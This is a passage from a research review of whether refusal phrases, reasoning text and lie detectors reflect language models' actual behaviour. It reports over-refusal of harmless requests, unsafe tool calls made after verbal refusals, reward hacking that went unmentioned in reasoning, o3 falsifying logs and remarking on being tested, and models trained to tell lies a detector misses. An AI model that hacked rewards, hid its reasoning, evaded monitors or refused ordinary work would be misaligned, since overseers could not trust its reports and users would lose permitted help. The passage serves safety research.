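The published rates also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the words, and that these requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. This helps explain why a classifier given only the presence of these words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. A classifier using an embedding, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the whole request, scored 0.83. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall,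 with the vocabulary contributing to the resemblance.

Requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the "blue team" of defenders, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for requests that didn't. Rewriting refused requests to remove the mention lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, though asking again might have produced some of that drop.

Safety training can create this sensitivity, and changing the training text can reduce it. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 models that had only learned to predict text, each on 2,000 examples that included 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. In some versions, an explanation of the request came before each refusal. Llama 2 70B answered 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained without explanations and 96% when trained with explanations written by GPT-4.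 Neither version gave harmful answers to XSTest's 200 harmful prompts. If both versions refused all 200, harmful prompts accounted for 69% of refusals by the model trained without explanations and 95% by the model trained with them.

One possible explanation comes from a small follow-up in which Si and colleagues replaced words such as "kill" with neutral ones such as "love" in five harmless prompts. The swap affected refusals less when the model had been trained on explanations, so that model probably relied less on individual words.

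### Recognition of harm inside the model

When a model refuses to explain how to kill the lights, it may have classified the request as harmful, or the wording may have triggered a refusal without any such classification. The reply is the same either way, so researchers look at the model's internal activity to tell the two cases apart.

Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages the refusal direction. In tests on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from a model's activity sharply reduced its refusals, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga can be dangerous.

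This doesn't show whether the model had come to represent yoga as harmful. The direction came from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, so adding it could have changed how the model assessed the request. It could also have triggered a refusal directly, in which case the model generated the claim that yoga is dangerous only to fit the refusal.

Other results suggest that recognising harm and refusing are at least partly separate. Cao and colleagues built a classifier that used a model's internal activity to sort XSTest prompts into harmful and harmless. Its precision and recall imply that it misjudged about 11% of the harmless prompts, whereas the four models in their main tests refused 17% to 58% of them. The activity evidently contained information about harmlessness that the replies didn't reflect.

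Wang and colleagues computed one direction from harmful prompts and another from harmless look-alikes that models tended to refuse. In Llama 2 7B, removing the second direction also stopped many refusals of harmful prompts, so the two overlapped. The researchers then subtracted the shared part from the second direction and removed only what was left. The model answered 66% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, up from 15%, while its compliance with harmful prompts rose only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

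A model can also continue a harmful reply, with no refusal phrase in it, while its internal activity indicates that the reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's reply at points partway through replies, and examined the internal activity at the marker. The later the marker appeared, the more clearly this activity distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply.

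Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found less separation between harm and refusal. In five open models, they compared the direction from harmless to harmful prompts with the direction from answered to refused harmful prompts. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.69 and 0.86. However, the refused prompts may also be the most blatantly harmful, which would make the directions similar even if the model represented harm and refusal separately. Together, these results suggest that models have overlapping representations of harm and refusal that researchers can partly separate.

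### The first few tokens

Safety training may do little beyond changing how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and found that the training's effect is often concentrated in the first few tokens. A model chooses each token to fit the text so far, so a reply that opens with "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal. Training can therefore prevent most harmful replies without making the model much less likely to continue one that has already started. Jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training) are more likely to work when that training affects only the opening.

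Arditi and colleagues used the same regularity to avoid generating whole replies. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that typically begin a model's refusals. For the Gemma models, the only such token was "I", and its probability separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well.

Later methods try to affect the reply beyond its opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with direct preference optimization, a standard method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the text of 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, the standard method still had some effect, but a much weaker one, with average suppression of 3.3 compared with 9.0 for staged training.

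Training a model only on refusal words can still make its replies safer. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) added a refusal direction to a model so that it refused everything, and found the 50 tokens whose probabilities this raised most consistently. They then trained the original model on 100 harmful prompts to imitate the refusing version, matching only the probabilities of those 50 tokens. They measured safety with trained judges instead of phrase matching. Averaged over seven tests, the share of unsafe replies fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama 3 8B.

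This worked because refusing in a chat consists of writing certain words, so training on the words also changes the behaviour, which isn't true of hedges. Scores on Li and colleagues' tests of general ability barely changed, but none of those tests used harmless prompts that look harmful, so the training could have increased false refusals without affecting the scores.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

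The link between words and behaviour is weaker for agents, models that can call tools, such as programs that transfer money or change a student's grade. Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts in sets of three. Each set presented a request in plain chat, then with tools available, and then with tools and added pressure. A language model judged whether the chat reply was a refusal. Fixed rules checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping an approval, so this measure didn't depend on what the agent wrote to the user.

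The table covers 384 harmful requests per model, without the added pressure. The last column follows from the researchers' other figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
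| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |

Every model was less likely to act unsafely on requests it refused in chat. Llama's rate of unsafe actions was about half as high on these requests, but Qwen's was only ten percentage points lower. Command R's figures look good mainly because it seldom used tools. It called one for 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Among requests refused in chat, safety reminders in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) reduced unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

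Some of the gap may come from phrasing, because the tool versions of the requests named the tools to use. The internal measurements suggest that a weaker refusal signal is also involved. Activity along the refusal direction was lower with tools than in chat for four of the five models, and lower activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring activity to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

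In that experiment, the refusal and the action came from separate conversations, but they can also occur in the same one. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that call a retrieval tool for a harmful request and then decline the request in words. The overall rate was 33.6% across seven open models. Someone who saw only the final text would take each of these responses for a safe refusal.

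Phrase lists are also harder to use with agents, because "I can't" may just mean that the model lacks the right tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counted a reply as a refusal only if the model objected to the request as harmful or disallowed, and reported statements about missing tools separately.

Most of this evidence shows that refusal phrases are a poor measure of safety, but little of it shows that training made them less reliable. The false alarms and misses come from the phrase lists themselves. The cyber-defence study and Gupta and colleagues' experiment tested only finished models. Si and colleagues did vary the training, and showed that it determines how closely refusals track harm. But their models hadn't learned to refuse beforehand, so although the plainer training produced a weak proxy, it didn't degrade an existing one.

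The closest thing to a test for tools is a pilot in *Before Retrieval Begins*, in which researchers trained models to refuse in text and then checked their tool calls. Three combinations of model and training method showed evidence that the refusals carried over to the calls without disrupting harmless use. Other runs are hard to interpret because Qwen2.5-7B repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests.

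### From rewarding refusals to rewarding safe content

Training has changed the meaning of refusal phrases most clearly where developers tried to reduce refusals. A model trained to refuse has to decide from the prompt whether to answer fully or decline. This is hard with dual-use requests, where the same information could help or harm. Someone who asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix probably wants to avoid an accident, but might not.

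*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a reward based on the content of the reply. The reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for direct help or indirect help, such as suggesting a safer course. For the question about cleaners, a model could say which products to keep apart and what to do after accidental exposure, without having to guess the user's intentions.

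OpenAI compared the two approaches in controlled experiments and in its products, where GPT-5 used the new approach and the earlier o3 did not. The new approach made replies to dual-use prompts safer, the remaining failures less severe, and the models substantially more helpful. Human and automated judges consistently preferred its replies. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence than the product comparison because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

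A careful partial answer may contain none of the 12 phrases. It would then get a refusal score of 0 and a safety score of 1, like the reply about the flat Earth. An evaluator who counted phrases could conclude that GPT-5 was less safe than o3, even though OpenAI found GPT-5's content safer. Training would have weakened the proxy without the model hiding anything. The size of the effect would depend on how often the new answers still include a phrase such as "I can't".

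Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECTOR*, also reward content rather than phrases. They consider phrase matching too brittle to use as a reward, so they have two models judge whether a reply is harmful. The model being trained earns a bonus when it stops partway through a reply to reflect on whether the reply is safe, provided that the final answer is harmless. If the answer is harmful, the same reflection earns a penalty. As with the Brier score for stated confidence, the reward for the words depends on the outcome, so a model can't raise its score by adding cautious remarks to a harmful answer.

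*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, in which the model still refuses harmful requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. Phrase matching should work better on these replies than on OpenAI's safe completions, because they still contain a refusal.

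## Word counts and lie detectors as signs of deception

Psychologists have used software to count certain kinds of words in people's statements, hoping to tell liars from truth-tellers. AI developers now search models' reasoning for words connected with cheating. Word counts rely on signs that liars may leave by accident, which are weak even in people who haven't been trained to avoid them. A model, however, may write openly in its reasoning about fooling a test. Such statements can be a good guide to cheating until training rewards or penalizes them.

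### Word cues to human lying

Research on single words as signs of lying began in the late 1970s. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) covering five kinds of cue. It reports an effect size g for each, which is the difference between the averages for liars and truth-tellers in standard deviations. Self-references, words for negative emotions and variety of vocabulary had no reliable connection with lying, though researchers had tested each at least 22 times. The effect was 0.37 for generalising terms such as "always", but from only four studies, and 0.31 for exclusive words such as "except" and "but", from 20 studies.

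An effect of 0.31 is small. If the use of exclusive words is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen liar and a randomly chosen truth-teller will differ in the expected direction about 59% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.59. This probability is Φ(0.31/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

According to the review, liars used more exclusive words, but Hauch et al. (2012) found that they used fewer. The review probably misstates the direction, because it reports that liars used more generalising words and more exclusive words but gives the two effects opposite signs.

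A larger 2015 meta-analysis, *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, combined 79 cues from 44 studies. It found that liars distanced themselves more from the events they described and, contrary to the other meta-analysis, expressed more negative emotions. The overall effect was again small and varied with the kind of event and the speaker's motivation. Liars expressed no more uncertainty than truth-tellers, so hedging isn't a useful sign of lying either.

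Combining cues doesn't help much. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* cites an estimate that the best possible detection rate from combined cues is 70%. It also describes a later reanalysis whose simulations showed that a slight bias towards publishing positive results would produce the same evidence even if people couldn't spot lies from words or behaviour at all. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* objects that such reanalyses rely almost entirely on studies done between 1970 and 1997, mostly on nonverbal behaviour and the voice, and barely include later research on the content of people's accounts of events. The objection is fair, but it supports carefully reading what an account contains more than counting its words.

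Some of the better cues to lying don't exist in writing. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* summarises a meta-analysis of nine speech cues across 41 studies, in which only a higher pitch and a slower response reliably accompanied lying, while the number of words did not. There is also little reason to expect human cues to carry over to language models, because the usual explanations for them involve mental strain and emotion.

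### Deciding when a model has lied

To test any sign of deception, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field doesn't yet have enough of them. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Repeating a common misconception doesn't count as deception in this sense.

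Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that has learned that whining gets it into the garden may whine at the door even when it doesn't need to go out. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. It can be hard to distinguish the last two kinds by observing a single episode, so Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit.

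The same ambiguity arises when training shapes what a model writes. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another used the summaries to decide on them. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. After training, the summaries described disfavoured applicants more critically, and the decisions still scored well on the biased data. The lack of any mention of nationality was therefore poor evidence that it played no part. It is much less clear whether the model was deceiving the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have learned to write more critically about some nationalities without planning to conceal anything. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely because the task was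 so narrow.

Instructions can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. Assistants have historically been reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. The model may then be playing a character, with no intention of misleading anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so the model could contradict what it said in another conversation and be honest both times.

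One workaround is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them, but researchers still have to establish what it believes. Another is to take the labels from the chain of thought. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, though perhaps not for future ones. But researchers can't use these labels to test whether reasoning text still reveals deception, because the labels would omit any deception that doesn't appear in the text.

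### Hacking terms in a Gemini training run

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It is easier to label than deception because the solution itself can contain the evidence. Google used this kind of evidence in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the safety card for one of its models. To estimate how training affects a model's reasoning, the company analysed an existing small run that had put direct pressure on the reasoning text and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, and the table gives them with the two relative changes as index numbers.

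| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solution features associated with reward hacking | 100 | 126 |
| Hacking-related terms | 100 | 39 |
| Share of hacks that went unmentioned | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward calculation no longer included the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

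Someone who tracked only the terms would have concluded that hacking fell by more than half, when the solutions suggest that it rose. The recall of a monitor that flagged every hack mentioned in the reasoning, and nothing else, would have dropped from about 89% to 64%. This is a clearer case of decoupling than any of the results on hedges or refusal phrases, because Google measured the behaviour separately from the words over the course of training and had a comparison run without the pressure.

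The use of hacking terms may have fallen much more than the disclosure of hacks. If hacks had increased in line with the solution features, from 1,000 to 1,260, unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Mentioned hacks would then have dropped by 10%, compared with 61% for hacking terms. The model may have referred to each hack fewer times or in different words. Some of the lost terms may also have come from honest work, since a model can write about a hack while deciding against it. On these assumptions, the word count exaggerated the loss of disclosure, and it fell while hacking rose.

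Solution features associated with hacking can also appear in honest solutions, so a 26% rise in them need not mean 26% more hacks. The figure is also relative, so it could describe a rise from 2% to 2.5% of solutions or from 50% to 63%. The comparison run, as Cheng quotes it, concerns mentions of hacking, so it doesn't rule out that hacking would have increased without any pressure on the reasoning, simply because the model had more time to find flaws in the reward. With one small run of each kind, the exact numbers could easily differ in another model or on other tasks.

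The figures also don't establish that the model concealed anything on purpose, since training favours silent hacks whenever silence scores better. A silent hack could come from a model that recognises what it is doing and leaves it out, or from one that no longer recognises this. Distinguishing the two would require either testing the model under changed circumstances, as Smith and colleagues recommend, or taking a measurement inside it.

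### Remarks about being tested

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. A reader might take this as a sign that the model is about to misbehave, or that it is behaving well only because someone may be checking. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI measured such remarks separately from the model's actions. They studied part of the reinforcement learning used to train the reasoning model o3, before any safety or alignment training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is outside the scenario's story. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game.

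Over this stretch, the model said it was in an alignment test in a growing share of its responses to such tests, from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. In many of the tests, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same. One test asked the model to fill in a survey privately and then give a copy to a safety board that could deny it upgrades. In that test, the model reasoned more and more about who might be checking, while its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended near where it had started.

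Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, the remarks became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives mattered more. In another test, several measures of evaluation awareness rose during training when the model was told that a high score would block its deployment, but not in a version where a low score would block it.

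The vocabulary also shifted. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on but became more common, and the model increasingly used them for whatever might be grading it. The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review. The model also used "Redwood", part of the name of an AI safety organisation, for many things to do with deception or evaluation. A word list written at the start of training would have missed many of the later remarks, and a count of "scoreboard" would have mixed ordinary uses with new ones.

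After this stretch and before deployment, o3 went through further training, including alignment training. In the log test, remarks about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test about blocked deployment, remarks rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

The log result looks like a success and may be one. In the Gemini run, the words became less frequent while the behaviour they described probably increased, but here the bad behaviour almost disappeared as well. OpenAI also wants to know why the model behaves well, and can't yet tell. A model could leave the log alone because falsifying it is wrong, or because it expects someone to check and no longer writes this down. A low rate of misaligned actions in a test fits both explanations, so distinguishing them requires knowing what the model would do when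 it believed nobody was watching. There is some reason to worry, because earlier work found that remarks about being checked had a causal influence on how often the finished o3 misbehaved.

### Training with a lie detector

If words can stop reflecting a model's internal state, one alternative is a detector that reads the network's internal activity. OpenAI warns that training against such a detector could teach a model to avoid it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests when this happens.

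DolusChat, the dataset built for the experiment, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a user's question about it, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a company's records show that its app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and one reply describes the incident while the other denies it. A reply counted as deceptive if it directly contradicted the preceding context. This definition doesn't consider intent, so the experiment is about false statements more than strategic deception.

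The detector was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, applied to activity in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of a reply. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, whose correct labels stood for the work of careful and expensive reviewers. They then simulated cheaper reviewers for the rest. These reviewers liked lies better than the truth unless the detector raised an alarm, in which case the lie was exposed. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful reply 1, and a detected lie −1. The probability that a reviewer preferred the truthful reply was

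e^R(truth) / (e^R(truth) + e^R(lie))

where R is the number of points. Reviewers therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. For a detected lie the formula gives about 12%, although Cundy and Gleave put it at 5%.

They trained models on these preferences in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of replies in the dataset. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, and a reward model trained on the preferences scores them. GRPO therefore lets the model explore replies, including lies, that the dataset doesn't contain. After training, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was deceptive, and its judgements agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

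The table gives results for three of the trained models, each on 100 questions.

| Training method | Detector's recall on the training data | Lies among the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the outcome switched abruptly. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their replies, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. A simple calculation shows that the models had learned something about the detector. If it caught a share t of lies at random, a lie would be worth

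2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

points on average. That is more than the 1 point for the truth only when t is below one third. At a recall of 57%, an average lie would earn about 0.3 points, so lying indiscriminately would have been a bad strategy. It paid because the model found lies of the sort that the detector missed.

DPO produced a more gradual change, with lies in under 25% of replies at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave think this is because DPO gives the model little chance to learn which lies escape detection. Its lying rate roughly followed the share of lies among the preferred replies. At a recall of 82%, that share would be 17% or 23%, depending on which figure for detected lies is right, and the model lied 15% of the time. In this setting, DPO seems to have copied the reviewers' mixture of truth and lies without learning to evade the detector, and it would presumably copy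 a mixture with more lies too.

The KL penalty, which kept the GRPO models close to their starting point, also made a large difference. When the detector caught around 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, and a strong one brought lying down towards zero. When the detector caught around 90%, the penalty mattered much less. With the very weakest penalties, the model's replies degenerated into a stock template. The penalty helped because the starting model was fairly honest, so it won't always help. In a different setting, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a KL penalty led models to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem.

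Recall depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. Allowing one in 1,000 truthful replies to set off the detector gave a recall of about 68%, while allowing one in 100 gave about 91%. GRPO models began to lie at a recall between these two. Since every false alarm creates unnecessary work for the expensive reviewers, a developer trying to save money has a reason to choose the setting with fewer false alarms, even though it is the more dangerous one.

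The experiment can't show that models learned to disguise their internal states, because Cundy and Gleave applied the detector to the activity of the original model as it processed each reply, never to the activity of the model in training. The model in training could affect the score only through the words it wrote. Although the detector used internal activity, it was in effect a sophisticated text classifier, and the researchers note that it relied somewhat on the syntax of a reply. Models evaded it by changing their wording, much as they would evade a word list.

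After training, the detector's scores also remained partly useful for telling lies from truthful replies, though the number of alarms alone did not show this. Almost all replies from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of the lies but also raised more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector recall above 90%, limited exploration, a strong KL penalty tied to an honest model, and monitoring that plays no part in training. Their results support this for DolusChat, but the exact thresholds probably won't transfer. Giving GRPO a more accurate reward model generally produced more lying at the same recall. This is worrying because larger models may also learn faster which lies succeed, though detectors tend to become more accurate as models grow. Developers of reasoning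 models also use weaker KL penalties than they once did, which weakens one of the recommended protections.

### Probes that seem to fail after training

A later study, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), suggests another reason to be careful about claims that training has defeated a detector. It examines linear probes, simple classifiers like Cundy and Gleave's, which are meant to identify the true answer from a model's internal activity. Other researchers had reported that such probes failed when models gave deceptive answers, sometimes doing worse than chance. In one of these cases, from Taufeeque and colleagues, the model had been trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but not against the probe.

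The study traces such failures to the examples used to build the probe. If the model is supposed to give the true answer in every example, and does, then the labels "this answer is true" and "this is the answer the model is supposed to give" always match, so the data can't determine which one the probe has learned. On questions where the model is supposed to answer falsely, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for detecting truth and its AUROC for detecting the prescribed answer must add up to 1. If it identifies the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.97, it will score 0.03 on truth, even though nothing has removed information about the truth from the model's internal activity.

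To separate the two, the researchers trained new probes on a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases and randomised the codes that stood for the answers. At the model's final layer, these probes identified the truth perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, while the original probes scored near zero. This held even for a model that, after training, answered falsely on every deceptive trial in the evaluation. Training had changed what the model said without erasing the information about what was true, which the original probes had never isolated.

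The perfect score comes from a controlled task in which the researchers knew the true answer and could supply deceptive examples. Some of their other ideas didn't hold up, including an apparent difference between models trained to deceive and models told to deceive. It didn't reappear in other model families when the researchers compared cases with matching behaviour. The study also doesn't rule out that someone could deliberately evade a probe. It cites research by Gupta and Jenner in which monitors that scored individual tokens became highly vulnerable to deliberate evasion, while probes that combined information across tokens remained robust.

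Building probes from mixed examples also runs into the problem that Smith and colleagues describe. Outside controlled tasks, developers would need cases of deception they could label with confidence to check whether a probe tracks the truth or the expected answer.

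## Readable reasoning as a sign of honest reasoning

Readers often assume that a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into their models or datasets also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. Here the text proxy is readable reasoning, and the internal state is whatever determined the answer.

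### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning text is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it contains the considerations that determined the answer. It is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model is given a physics question with four options and a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The model would have chosen A without the remark, but it chooses C and writes a fluent derivation that doesn't mention the professor. The reasoning is readable but unfaithful, and a monitor reading it has little chance of discovering what swayed the answer.

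Suppose a user asks a chemistry question in English, and the model works through every step in Chinese before giving the right answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility and coverage separately, each from 0 to 4. This reasoning would get 0 for legibility because it isn't in the user's language, but 4 for coverage because it contains everything the user would need to reach the answer. A monitor that reads Chinese could still follow all of it.

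A complete derivation may have played no part in producing the answer, so coverage doesn't establish faithfulness. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the prompt or the reasoning text and observing the effect. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches each test to a kind of failure. Adding a cue to the prompt can expose a justification that the model wrote for an answer it had already settled on. Altering the steps shows whether the answer depends on the text. Rewording the text without changing its meaning can reveal information hidden in the exact words, because losing that information should lower performance.

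### Necessary and optional reasoning

The case for reading a chain of thought rests partly on how language models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one only after the model writes it as a token and reads it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory.

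The text therefore holds information the model uses, but people may not be able to understand it. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human writing gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. Training that rewards only outcomes may not preserve that tendency, which is one reason they consider monitorability fragile.

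Models also tend to write out thoughts when they don't need to. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" in the reasoning of misbehaving models, but it's unclear how often the models needed to write them to misbehave. This matters because training could more easily remove such phrases if the models don't need them.

Even when a model must write out its reasoning to complete a task, the text may not reveal everything. The incriminating part could be short enough for the model to work out internally, leaving only harmless steps in the text. Some harmful actions also need hardly any reasoning.

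### Hints that change the answer

In the best-known test of faithfulness, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young summarises their results and runs a similar test on other models.

Both studies used six kinds of hint with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge. In Young's versions, one hint cites a professor's opinion and another states that the model chose the target answer in an earlier conversation. Others give the answer in the question's metadata, describe what an automated grader accepts, or offer an answer obtained through unauthorised access. The sixth adds no text but reorders the options so that the target answer always comes first.

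Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. A hint counted as influential if the answer changed to the one it suggested. The score was then

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Chen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the rate modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints as a form of reward hacking, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

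Young takes the last result as a sign that training on outcomes decouples behaviour from reasoning. But a rate that stays below 2% hasn't necessarily fallen, and the proxy may have been weak from the start, as in Yan and Hewitt's word-limit task. Rates like these are a baseline for judging whether later training makes reasoning less faithful.

Young's own figures are higher. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. Excluding the reordered options, hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted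 a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the hosted model may have changed.

The counting method makes a large difference. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that matched certain phrases, such as one about what the professor believes, and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, phrases then panel |
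|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models swayed by the professor's opinion seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but only about half the time in a way that showed the opinion mattered. Either kind of mention could help a monitor looking for outside influence, so the lower figure may understate how useful the text is.

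Some of the apparent omissions may also not be omissions at all. Young ran each question without a hint only once, and a model whose answers vary between runs could have switched to the suggested option by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more broadly that these tests treat failure to mention a hint as unfaithfulness, which assumes that a step-by-step narrative could capture a network's computation. No readable text could list everything that affected an answer, but this is a weaker defence when the text leaves out the factor that changed the answer.

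The reasoning is still more revealing than the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but an answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't normally need an explanation.

A model that scores high on legibility can still leave out hints that influenced its answers. Emmons and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on hard problems it had solved, and the reasoning scored 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. The same model left out a quarter of the influential hints in Young's test and well over half in Chen and colleagues'. However, Emmons and colleagues chose problems hard enough to require reasoning, while a model can follow a hint such as a professor's suggestion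 without reasoning.

### Reasoning that the task requires

Emmons and others at Google DeepMind based an argument on this difference in an earlier paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). If a model can answer without reasoning, the text may only rationalise an answer the network has already computed. If the model needs the reasoning to succeed, they argued, it has to reveal that reasoning, and a monitor can read it. Their tests of necessary reasoning found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026).

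METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) with clues that take some work to use. It chose maths problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten and that had whole-number answers with no options to choose from, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. In one puzzle, a software log gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how often each model could work out a clue without reasoning, and classed the clue as requiring reasoning if the rate was 1% or less.

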